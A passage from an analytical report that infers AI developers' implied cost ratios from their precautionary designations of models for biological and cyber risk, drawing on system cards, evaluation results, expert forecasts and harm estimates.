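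The minimum is also less reliable because Anthropic decided on the safeguards early. After launching Sonnet 3.7, it resolved to put them on its next most advanced model whether or not it had found them necessary by then. It wanted to be ready before it needed them and expected to improve them through use. If the safeguards cost $50 million and practice using them was worth $40 million, a false positive would cost only $10 million. Designating at a 10% probability would then imply a harm term of at least $90 million, but an outsider who overlooked the value of practice would calculate a minimum of $450 million.

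Anthropic's policy may not have left it much choice either. As Anthropic described the policy, it required the stronger safeguards for any model the company had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold, but Anthropic presented its decision as extra caution that the policy allowed. If the policy is read literally, the decision reflects the cutoff Anthropic chose when it wrote the rule, and is little evidence of how it weighed the two errors in May 2025.

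Anthropic said it might return Opus 4 to ordinary safeguards if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold. If Anthropic thought this was likely, the designation was partly temporary and the minimum for R is lower. By June 2026, Anthropic was using the same kind of filter on all its recent frontier models.

OpenAI made its first precautionary designation for biology in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user, as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it gave the same explanation for GPT-5 in August. If "no definitive evidence" meant a probability of about 8% that the system could give such help, OpenAI's R was at least 11.5.

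The designations that followed add little evidence about R, because OpenAI carried the classification forward from earlier models. OpenAI treated GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming, as High in biology because it had done so with GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) likewise refers to the company's other recent models. OpenAI didn't extend the classification to every model it released, though. According to its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), it first treated a model in its faster Instant series as High in May 2026.

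OpenAI's scoring also makes its designations more cautious. When OpenAI checks whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as correct answers so that they don't make the model look less capable than it is. GPT-5.3-Codex refused or gave a deliberately limited answer to 8.3% of the questions on one biology test. If a model answered 50% of a test correctly and refused another 8%, OpenAI would record 58%, which could put the model over the cutoff. An outsider who assumed ordinary scoring would mistakenly attribute the resulting designation to a low cutoff.

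Google DeepMind, by contrast, judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro was below its threshold. It found that the model gave accurate and occasionally usable information, but generally not instructions complete enough to help attackers significantly. The two companies could have reached these different decisions with the same cost ratio, so the decisions don't show that Google DeepMind cares less than OpenAI about a missed danger. If both had an R of 20, which corresponds to a cutoff of about 4.8%, OpenAI would designate a model at a probability of 8% and Google DeepMind would leave one undesignated at 2%. Their thresholds also describe different capabilities, so the two probabilities would be for different things.

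### Claude Mythos 5 and the two weapons thresholds

By 2026, Anthropic was treating the lower of its two weapons thresholds as crossed unless it had good reason to think otherwise. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, says it would put the model over that threshold "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". Some test results fell below the scores Anthropic considered notable. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long virology tasks, where the notable score was 0.80. In a test of evading the screening of DNA orders, it produced workable designs for 2 of 10 pathogens, while even the lower level of concern required all 10. But it scored 0.56 on a virology quiz on which experts averaged about 0.22, and experts who probed the model rated it highly.

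Anthropic's decision evidently depended heavily on its prior. If it thought before testing that there was a 60% chance that Mythos 5 had crossed the lower threshold, an R of only 0.7 would be enough for it to designate the model by default.

Anthropic was much less sure about the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Its strongest evidence of the capability came from an exercise in crop protection. Six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered plant disease. Three of the biologists were experts in plant diseases and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three microbiologists' teams outperformed every team with a plant disease expert, so the model may have made up for the microbiologists' lack of expertise. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

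However, Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it sometimes carried out plans even after detecting flaws in them. In a separate trial of catastrophic scenarios, none of the five teams using the model produced a plan free of critical gaps. Anthropic also could not check in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was near the higher threshold but had not crossed it, because the model could not replace most kinds of world-class expertise.

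The same system card states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This resembles wording that Anthropic had removed from the higher threshold two weeks earlier, although the old threshold also required a more destructive weapon. The decision therefore depended heavily on the difference between helping a team of experts and substituting for an expert.

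A threshold that requires a complete set of abilities also makes it easier to justify a decision not to designate. To conclude that a model has the capability, a developer needs evidence that it can handle every stage of making a weapon, but a single stage it can't handle is enough to conclude that it doesn't. Suppose there are three independent stages, and Anthropic thinks there is a 60% chance the model can handle each one. The probability that it can handle all three is then only about 22%. Anthropic could expect the model to help at any given stage and still honestly conclude that it is probably below the threshold.

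Anthropic declined to designate the model but still acted on the risk. It released the public version, Claude Fable 5, with new classifiers (filters that detect particular kinds of request). When they detect advanced biology research, they pass the request to an older model in Anthropic's own apps or block it. Anthropic planned to give vetted researchers access to the model's full abilities.

Suppose Anthropic thought there was a 20% chance that Mythos 5 had crossed the higher threshold. Its refusal to designate the model would then imply an R of at most 4, and its decision to add the classifiers would imply an R of at least 4. These decisions concern different safeguards, so the two bounds can't be combined to conclude that R is exactly 4. The maximum applies only to the protections that a designation would have added to those Anthropic had already adopted. Under Anthropic's policy, a designation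 would probably not have added much, so the refusal is very weak evidence about its cost ratio. The classifiers are better evidence, even though no threshold required them.

Anthropic wrote that it had made the classifiers broad and robust, but less precise, so that it could launch Fable 5 sooner. It would rather block some legitimate biology requests for a while than delay the whole product. Both losses belong in the loss term, so an estimate based only on refused requests will leave out the delay that Anthropic avoided.

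Anthropic reached the same pair of conclusions about Claude Opus 5 in July, and about Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. It said it held its judgement of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and it kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. Repeating these decisions doesn't narrow the range for R much, because the safeguards stay the same whether or not the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic says that when a model's safeguards already keep the risk low, it may go into less detail about whether the model has crossed a threshold.

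### How OpenAI reached High for cybersecurity

OpenAI's cyber decisions are easier to compare because the company gave several similar models similar tests. It left GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex below the High level. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because the model had met all the company's "canary thresholds" (test scores that serve as warning signs), so OpenAI could not rule out the capability.

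The tests cover three skills that OpenAI found in every severely harmful cyber incident it studied. Capture-the-flag puzzles require the model to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. CVE-Bench measures how consistently the model can exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications. The Cyber Range requires it to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
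|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag puzzles | Same level as GPT-5.3-Codex | Same level as GPT-5.2-Codex |
| CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |
| OpenAI's decision | Below High | High, as a precaution |

OpenAI explained that GPT-5.2-Codex lacked the necessary consistency. If OpenAI judged consistency by CVE-Bench, the pass mark lay between 87% and 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap between the models was about 3 attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. The improvement on the Cyber Range was much clearer. OpenAI's leaders also considered other evidence, so they may not have relied on the CVE-Bench gap.

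The designation rule bounds R. OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for the High capability, and it designated the first model to pass them all. Suppose a model with the capability would pass all three 95% of the time, a model without it would do so 30% of the time, and OpenAI's prior probability that the model had the capability was 10%. Passing raises that probability to about 26%, so designating the model implies an R of at least 2.8. Failing any test lowers it to about 0.8%, so not designating the model implies an R of at most 126.

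That range is wide because developers choose warning tests that a dangerous model would almost certainly pass. A model that fails one is therefore very unlikely to have the capability, and almost any cost ratio would justify ordinary safeguards for it. The same reasoning will apply to most decisions of this kind.

Outside testing gave a less clear picture of the new model. Irregular, a security company, found that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of its network-attack challenges, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 100% for GPT-5.2-thinking, another model that OpenAI had not designated. The new model did slightly worse than both at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Irregular ran the older models with different software, which makes the comparison unreliable. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of a harder set of challenges that required planning an attack in several stages. An evaluator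 who gave these results more weight could reasonably have estimated a probability well below 26%, and the same designation would then imply a higher minimum for R.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision more definitely than the system card did. Fortune (2026) quotes him calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", whereas OpenAI's announcement said the company lacked definitive evidence. A reader who took Altman's statement to mean a probability of 90% could infer only that R is at least 0.11, which reveals almost nothing about OpenAI's caution.

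OpenAI may also have had a high prior by then. It had already said, with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that it expected cyber capabilities to keep improving rapidly. If that expectation raised its prior for GPT-5.3-Codex from 10% to 40%, the same test results would imply a probability of about 68%, and R would only have to be about 0.5.

### Astra and the designations of late 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI treated all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as High for cybersecurity but not Critical, its highest level. The two stronger models could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits, but OpenAI reported that in testing they could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on well-defended targets. If those test results lowered the probability that the models had the Critical capability to 2%, OpenAI's R at that level was at most 49.

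OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had given the same reason for designating GPT-5.3-Codex as High, but it waited until 1 September to designate Astra. Help Net Security reported in August that OpenAI was still testing the model and planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate it before deployment.

One explanation for the difference is that a Critical designation can cost OpenAI far more than a High one. The framework, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*, requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A doubt that was enough for a High designation may therefore not be enough for a Critical one. OpenAI may instead have waited because it would soon have better evidence and had already put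 stricter security in place.

OpenAI's decision not to designate the model in August doesn't show indifference to the danger, because the model already had more than ordinary safeguards. Suppose OpenAI thought the Critical capability 30% likely in August and 80% likely in September. Declining to designate at 30% would imply an R of at most 2.3, and so suggest indifference, only if OpenAI had left the model under ordinary safeguards. Designating at 80% does imply an R of at least 0.25, but that bound is nearly useless because almost anyone would take precautions at 80%.

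Anthropic's November 2026 designation for automated research poses a different problem because Anthropic was looking ahead to future models. Here p is the probability of something that may not have happened yet, and a false positive would mean preparing too early.

### Two models in April 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI published its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) on 23 April. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested both models on a simulated attack on a corporate network, which takes 32 steps to complete, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5. OpenAI designated GPT-5.5 as High for cybersecurity, but Mythos Preview met no cyber threshold because Anthropic's policy no longer had one.

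Anthropic had no cyber threshold under which it could designate Mythos Preview, so the lack of a designation wasn't a decision from which R can be inferred. From the text alone, a reader might conclude that OpenAI took a precaution and Anthropic did nothing. An outsider who counted Mythos Preview as an undesignated model and put the probability of a dangerous cyber capability at 50% would then infer, without basis, that Anthropic's R was at most 1.

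OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general release with its strongest safeguards to date. But Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to a limited group of partners for defensive security work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required these restrictions. It had judged the catastrophic risk from the model to be low under the policy's categories.

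Anthropic's release decision is much better evidence of its cost ratio than its policy text. The company gave up general sales of its most capable model, presumably because it expected a benefit. At a probability of 50%, the restriction implies an R of at least 1 for that step, whereas the policy text implies an R of at most 1. Anthropic wrote in its June launch announcement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that models of this class had "reached a threshold where they present significant risks", but its policy still contained no such threshold for cyberattacks.

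Anthropic could also have had other motives for restricting the model. It might have lacked the computing capacity to serve the public, or wanted the publicity of a model too dangerous to release. Its later releases fit a concern about misuse and make a shortage of capacity less likely as the main reason. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so they should cost about the same to run. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone once it had classifiers that could detect cyber requests and divert them to an older model, but it kept Mythos 5, which lacks those classifiers, for vetted partners.

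The comparison still doesn't show that Anthropic had a higher R than OpenAI. Suppose two companies each expect $1 billion of harm from releasing a capable model without protection, and withholding the model would cost each of them $500 million. One has no good filters, so it would withhold the model if the probability of the capability was above 50%. The other has filters that cost $20 million and avert 80% of the harm. Withholding its model would avert at most a further $200 million of harm, at an extra cost of $480 million, so it would choose the filters even if it was certain of the capability.

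### A laboratory test of the 2025 designations

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, provides some of the outcome data that most designations lack. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks that together modelled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Two groups had internet access, and one of them could also use AI models. The trial ran from June to August 2025, so it tested models from about the time of the first precautionary designations.

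The main measure was whether participants completed the whole sequence of core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. Using a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points in favour of the internet to 6 points in favour of AI. In relative terms, AI could have reduced the completion rate by more than three quarters or multiplied it by 2.8.

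The secondary results were slightly more favourable to AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and in an analysis that pooled the tasks, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with AI. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so this estimate is also compatible with no benefit. The researchers ran this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

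The trial is only weak evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI designated harmless models, because so few people finished the sequence that it couldn't distinguish well between a useless assistant and a very useful one. By a rough likelihood calculation, the main result is only about 2.6 times as probable if AI makes no difference as if it doubles the completion rate. A developer that gave a doubling a 10% chance before the trial should lower that to about 4% afterwards. With an R of 49, its cutoff would be 2%, so it would still designate the model.

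The trial also covered less than the thresholds do. Completing these tasks is only part of making a weapon, and a model might help more with planning or with obtaining materials. The novices may differ from the people a threshold describes, such as someone with a science degree who is determined to cause harm. The trial could understate or overstate how much a model would help real attackers, because they would also face obstacles that the trial left out.

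Even proof that the 2025 models lacked the capability would not show that the designations were bad decisions. A developer that designates a model when it sees a 10% chance of the capability should expect to be wrong nine times out of ten. It accepts those errors because it thinks one missed danger would be worse than nine unnecessary sets of safeguards. The developers would deserve criticism if they had claimed to find the capability, or if they had kept expensive safeguards on the same models after strong evidence against it. This trial shows neither, although it does give developers a reason to put less weight on written biology tests when they predict what novices can do in a laboratory.

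### The bounds and the beliefs they require

The table shows R = (1 − p)/p for the decisions above. Under its assumptions, the Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 decisions imply that Anthropic's R for its 2025 biological safeguards is between 9 and 49, and the two Codex decisions imply that OpenAI's R for High cyber safeguards is between 2.8 and 126. The decisions about GPT-5.6 and Astra imply only that OpenAI's R for Critical safeguards is between 0.25 and 49.

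| Decision | Illustrative p | Bound on R | What the bound assumes about beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4: stronger safeguards | 10% | At least 9 | "Could not rule out" meant about 1 in 10, and Anthropic expected the safeguards to last |
| Claude Sonnet 4: ordinary safeguards | 2% | At most 49 | Anthropic still saw a small chance of the capability; at 0.1% the maximum is 999 |
| ChatGPT agent and GPT-5: High in biology | 8% | At least 11.5 | "No definitive evidence" meant well below even odds |
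| Gemini 3 Pro: below the weapons threshold | 2% | At most 49 | Google DeepMind was fairly sure, by its own definition of the capability |
| Claude Mythos 5: over the lower weapons threshold | 60% | At least 0.7 | Experience with earlier models had already made the capability likely |
| Claude Mythos 5: below the higher weapons threshold | 20% | At most 4, for any further safeguards only | "Near the border" meant about 1 in 5 |
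| Claude Fable 5: new biology classifiers | 20% | At least 4 | The same 1 in 5, with the higher threshold as the relevant danger |
| GPT-5.2-Codex: below High in cyber | 0.8% | At most 126 | The prior was 10%, and a dangerous model would rarely fail a test |
| GPT-5.3-Codex: High in cyber | 26% | At least 2.8 | The prior was 10%, and a safe model would pass all the tests 30% of the time |
| Claude Mythos Preview: restricted release | 50% | At least 1 | Anthropic restricted access because it feared misuse |
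| GPT-5.6: below Critical in cyber | 2% | At most 49 | Failed attacks in testing left only a small chance of the capability |
| Astra: Critical in cyber | 80% | At least 0.25 | "Believed" meant well above even odds |
| Anthropic's automated-research designation | 60% | At least 0.7 | p refers to progress that Anthropic expected, including from future models |

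## Outside estimates of probability and harm

The bounds in the previous section depend on illustrative probabilities, and developers publish no estimate of the harm that a designation is meant to prevent. Outside researchers have begun to estimate how much harm dangerous models could do, using crime statistics for cyberattacks and expert forecasts for biological weapons.

### Harm from cyberattacks

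*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates how much harm a capable model would add each year if anyone could use it. For each kind of attack, the expected harm is

number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

The paper divides cybercrime into ten kinds of attack, from phishing by unskilled criminals to national-scale sabotage. Without AI, they cause about $500 billion of harm a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. This estimate comes from an earlier study that combined British and American victim surveys with figures for global cybersecurity spending. The paper treats the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound.

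For phishing, the paper assumes 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed and cost the victim $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. It assumes AI adds 20% more attempts, and 12% of those succeed. The added harm is 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion. For ransomware attacks on large organisations, it assumes AI adds 5,000 attempts, of which 60% succeed at $4 million each, adding $12 billion. The 60% is the share of runs in which Claude Mythos Preview completed the UK government's simulated attack on a corporate network. The added harm from all ten kinds totals $67.9 billion a year for a model of that ability.

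The calculation includes only attacks that would not have happened without AI. If the 80 million existing phishing attempts also succeeded 12% of the time, that would add $16 billion.

To allow for different ways of releasing a model, the paper multiplies the harm by a measure of how exposed the model is to attackers. Public access has a multiplier of 1.

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
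|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading the weights | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's service | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion |

The paper openly acknowledges that it assumed much of this. It cites no source for the multipliers, and it chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack so that they would add up to $500 billion. It also leaves out the harm that defensive uses of AI could prevent, although about 73% of the added harm comes from low-skill attacks, against which it rates AI defences as most mature. If those defences prevented half of the added harm from low-skill attacks, the total added harm would fall to $43.1 billion, and if they prevented all of it, the total would fall to $18.25 billion.

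Most of these doubts don't change the conclusion that public access to such a model adds more than $1 billion of expected harm a year. The paper takes the $1 billion figure from a California law, although the law applies it to a single incident. With the lowest baseline and no low-skill harm, the estimate is still about $3.7 billion. The assumed number of extra skilled attacks would have to be nearly four times too high for that estimate to fall below $1 billion. The figure for vetted customers is much less certain because it depends almost entirely on the multipliers.

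Most of the $67.9 billion does not depend on the dangerous capability. By the same method, a model that never completes the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion in harm, mainly by helping with phishing and other simple crimes. The harm term compares a model that has the capability with one that lacks it, so the $18 billion difference is a better starting point. The paper assumes that safety filters cut exposure to skilled attackers by 45%, which would avert about $8.1 billion of that difference.

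The paper doesn't estimate what the filters cost in lost sales, refused requests and delay, so this still isn't a cost ratio. R would be about 3 if they cost $2 billion a year and about 80 if they cost $100 million. Dividing the $67.9 billion by the $1 billion reference point shows how far exposure would have to fall (to about 1.5% of public access) for the harm to reach a level the paper calls acceptable, but it doesn't give R.

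### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The same formula applies to biological weapons, but there are no crime statistics to put into it. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that the paper assigns no values to the number of attempts or the harm per success. Outsiders therefore have to rely on expert judgement.

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first unconditionally and then assuming various hypothetical AI capabilities and safeguards.

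| Scenario | Median expert's annual probability |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row include protections against users who try to trick a model into helping them, a ban on releasing the weights of frontier models, and a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. Together they cut the added risk by about 89%, from 0.95 percentage points to 0.1. No AI developer could achieve this alone, because the screening requires legislation.

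Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers would then imply an annual risk of 1.5%.

A later survey suggests that forecasters did not draw this conclusion. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, asked 77 people how likely a similar outbreak was in 2028, and the median answer was again 0.3%. The surveys aren't strictly comparable, because the later one questioned different people and also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion of damage. Still, a test result may seem less alarming once a model has achieved it and nothing terrible has followed.

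Parry and colleagues also asked for predictions about the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, before the forecasters knew its results. The median forecaster expected 12% of novices to complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with both the internet and AI. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists did worst, predicting 40% for the AI group, while the generalist forecasters predicted 16%. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

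Experts thus expected AI to take longer to pass a written test than it did, and to help more in a laboratory than it did. Forecasters also disagreed about the risk itself. In the first round of the later survey, a quarter put it at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The range narrowed considerably after they saw the trial results and one another's forecasts, though they could still have converged on a wrong estimate.

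### Putting a price on biological misuse

Calculating a harm term requires estimates of deaths or dollars as well as probabilities. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives both for attacks by individuals or very small groups. Righetti starts with the number of people who have a given level of training, then estimates how many could make a virus, how many would get past the authorities, how many would try in a given year, how often a release would become an epidemic, and how many people would die.

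An AI system has the dangerous capability if it raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus by ten percentage points, for instance from 1% to 11%, and helps them write an attack plan that expert judges consider satisfactory. Righetti estimates that such a system would increase the number of people able to make a known virus from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic would rise less steeply, from 0.15% to about 1%, partly because graduates are less likely to attempt an attack than people with doctorates in laboratory biology.

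The result is about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. At $8.75 million per life, a value used by the US government, that is roughly $100 billion, with a range of $10 billion to $1 trillion. Six subject experts and five generalist forecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates imply about 6,000 additional deaths, or $50 billion. The medians for the six experts alone differ by only 2,000 deaths, or about $18 billion. All the reviewers had read a draft containing the original estimates, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

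These central figures are medians, but a developer minimising expected cost should use the mean. A small chance of an enormous epidemic raises the mean above the median. For example, if the harm has a lognormal distribution with a median of $100 billion and a 90% range of $10 billion to $1 trillion, its mean is about $270 billion.

### Deriving thresholds from a stated limit on risk

Outsiders would have to infer less if developers stated how much risk they accept. Koessler and colleagues propose that a company first state this limit, then model how a capability could lead to harm, and finally set its capability threshold at the level where the estimated harm exceeds the limit. When they wrote in 2024, companies seemed to focus more on whether a capability could cause great harm than on how likely that harm was.

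Regulators of other industries already set limits of this kind. In the UK nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public per year of a plant's operation is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Regulators in such industries commonly require operators whose risk falls between two limits to keep reducing it until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit, which describes a cost ratio without giving a number.

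A similar limit for AI would let outsiders calculate a cutoff. Suppose a developer said that no model may add more than 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of a major epidemic. The survey's median expert estimated that a model matching the virologists would add 1.2 points. The expected increase would then reach the limit when the probability that the model has this capability is 0.1/1.2, or about 8%, which corresponds to an R of 11. If the capability would add only 0.5 points, as Righetti's reviewers estimated for the capability they considered, the cutoff is 20% and R is 4. For outsiders to calculate the cutoff, the developer would therefore have to publish its model of the harm along with its limit.

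Setting the limit requires the same value judgements as choosing a cost ratio. According to Koessler and colleagues, someone has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and what to do about uncertainty. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to make these decisions. They also warn that a company could be tempted to produce low estimates of risk to stay within its limit, and that current estimates are unreliable. For now, they would use the limits to inform capability thresholds, but not to settle any decision automatically.

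More recent work focuses on improving the estimates. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, recommend Bayesian networks, which link many uncertain quantities so that evidence about one updates the probabilities of the others. In a network for phishing, the quantities might include how realistic AI-written messages are and how many an attacker can send. The paper doesn't propose a specific limit, but a developer that published its network would show how it arrived at a probability, and critics could replace the parts they disputed.

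### A full inference for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's precautionary designation of Claude Opus 4 is a suitable case because the capability in question, helping people with basic scientific training to make biological weapons, is close to the one whose harm Righetti estimated. The inference requires a probability that Opus 4 had this capability, an estimate of the harm if it did, and the share of that harm the safeguards would avert.

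None of the surveys asked specifically about Opus 4. The experts who expected such capabilities between 2030 and 2040 would presumably have given a low probability, while the forecasters who expected AI to more than double novices' success in the laboratory might have given a high one. Values of 2%, 10% and 50% cover most of this disagreement. This analysis uses harms of $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. It assumes that Anthropic's safeguards would avert half of the harm for one year, since a developer can't impose DNA screening on other companies.

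The minimum for R depends only on the probability. The harm is needed to calculate the loss that Anthropic would have been willing to bear. Designating is worthwhile as long as the safeguards cost less than the probability times the share of the harm averted times the harm. With a probability of 10% and a harm of $100 billion, that is 0.1 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $5 billion.

| Probability | Minimum R | Greatest acceptable loss if the harm is $10 billion | If it is $100 billion | If it is $1 trillion |
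|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| 10% | 9 | $500 million | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| 50% | 1 | $2.5 billion | $25 billion | $250 billion |

A company that held one of these pairs of estimates and cared about all the harm would have accepted any loss up to the amount shown. The designation implies only that Anthropic expected to lose no more than that.

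The largest loss in the table is 2,500 times the smallest, because the harm estimates vary by a factor of 100 and the probability estimates by a factor of 25. If the safeguards could avert anywhere from 10% to 90% of the harm, the ratio would be nine times larger.

Better tests of AI models would do little to narrow the harm estimate, because most of the uncertainty is about terrorists and viruses. Righetti's reviewers were uncertain by a factor of about 10 over how many people could make a virus, about 100 over the chance of an epidemic, and about 1,000 over the expected deaths. The average harm matters more here than the median, and using the average of $270 billion instead of the median of $100 billion raises the acceptable loss in the middle of the table from $5 billion to about $13 billion.

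Some combinations in the table are less plausible than others because a weaker capability is both more likely and less harmful. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model gives attackers modest help, which would cause $20 billion of harm, and a 5% chance that it gives them the full help that Righetti describes, which would cause $100 billion. The expected harm is $6 billion from the first possibility and $5 billion from the second, or $11 billion in total. An outsider who multiplied the 30% chance of modest help by the $100 billion of harm from full help would get $30 billion, nearly three times as much. The cell that combines a 50% probability with $1 trillion of harm probably reflects this mistake.

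The harm figures also describe a world where attackers can get help from AI systems in general. Restricting one company's model prevents less harm if attackers can switch to another company's. If three quarters of them switched, Anthropic's safeguards would prevent 12.5% of the harm instead of 50%, and every loss in the table would be a quarter as large.

An outsider who knew the cost of the safeguards could reverse the calculation to find the smallest harm that would justify them. If they cost $50 million, the harm would need to be at least $5 billion at a probability of 2%, $1 billion at 10%, and $200 million at 50%. All three are below the lowest outside estimate, $10 billion. If the safeguards were that cheap, the designation of Opus 4 would not be evidence of unusual caution, because even a company that took the threat of biological weapons much less seriously than most of these experts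 would have made it.

### Whose probabilities are these?

The main objection to the exercise is that it uses forecasters' beliefs in place of Anthropic's. Unlike the forecasters, Anthropic had tested Opus 4. If the forecasters would have put the probability at 2% and Anthropic put it at 40%, an outsider using the forecasters' figure would infer that R was at least 49, when Anthropic's decision implies only that R was at least 1.5. Averaging more forecasts would not fix this, because it would give a more precise estimate of the forecasters' opinion, not of Anthropic's.

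An outsider should use forecasts made before the decision, by people with access to evidence similar to Anthropic's. Forecasters who had seen the laboratory trial knew something that Anthropic could not have known in May 2025. Using their revised estimates would make the company look more cautious than it was, since a low probability implies a high R. Even with earlier forecasts, the virologists and the generalist forecasters disagreed widely about the trial, and outsiders cannot tell which group Anthropic's staff resembled.

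Outside estimates are more useful for judging a decision than for discovering what the developer valued. A reader who accepts the middle figures in the table can conclude that designating Opus 4 was right if the safeguards cost less than $5 billion, whatever Anthropic believed. That conclusion depends on the reader's own beliefs and values, which is appropriate for judging whether the decision was good for society.

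Outsiders can also use the estimates to learn about a developer when it declines to designate a model. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 under ordinary safeguards at the same time as Opus 4. If the stronger safeguards would have cost $50 million for Sonnet 4 and averted half of a $100 billion harm, they would have been worthwhile at any probability of the capability above 0.1%. Anthropic must have thought the capability less likely than that, expected the safeguards to cost more or achieve less, or given the harm less weight than Righetti does. An outsider can't tell which is true but can ask Anthropic.

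Comparing two developers removes the need to estimate the size of the harm, which is the most uncertain input. Suppose outside experts see a 5% chance that one company's model has a capability and a 20% chance that another's does. The first company designates its model and the second does not. If both companies agree with the experts, and both would avert the same share of the same harm, the second must expect to pay at least four times as much for safeguards as the first does. This ratio is the same whether the harm is $10 billion or $1 trillion, because the harm cancels out. If the second company's safeguards turn out to be no more expensive than the first's, the second company either puts a lower probability on the danger than the experts do or gives the harm less weight than the first company does.

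## What delays and restricted releases cost developers

A cutoff implies the ratio of two costs but not the size of either. Spending can help show the size, because a developer that knowingly gives up $1 billion to avoid a harm must value avoiding it at $1 billion or more. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training, held back finished models and put more resources into safeguards. Both companies said some of these steps had been costly, but neither seems to have given a dollar figure.

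### From money forgone to the size of the harm

Let C be what a developer expects a precaution to cost, and D the amount by which it expects the precaution to lower the probability of a harm. Let V be the harm as the developer values it, in dollars. The precaution is worth taking if D × V is at least C, so a developer that takes it behaves as if

V ≥ C / D.

This is the cost-loss rule again, where D is the probability of the capability multiplied by the share of the harm that the safeguards avert. If the probability is 10% and the safeguards avert half the harm, D is five percentage points.

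The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year. If a two-week pause cost the company a tenth of its revenue for those two weeks, it would cost $40 billion × 0.1 × 2/52, or about $0.15 billion. If the pause also lowered the chance of a serious harm by one percentage point, choosing to pause would imply that OpenAI valued avoiding that harm at no less than $0.15 billion / 0.01, or $15 billion. This figure only illustrates the method, because the tenth and the percentage point are assumptions and the revenue figure comes from a press report.

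| Cost of the precaution | Minimum V if D is 0.1 points | Minimum V if D is 1 point | Minimum V if D is 5 points |
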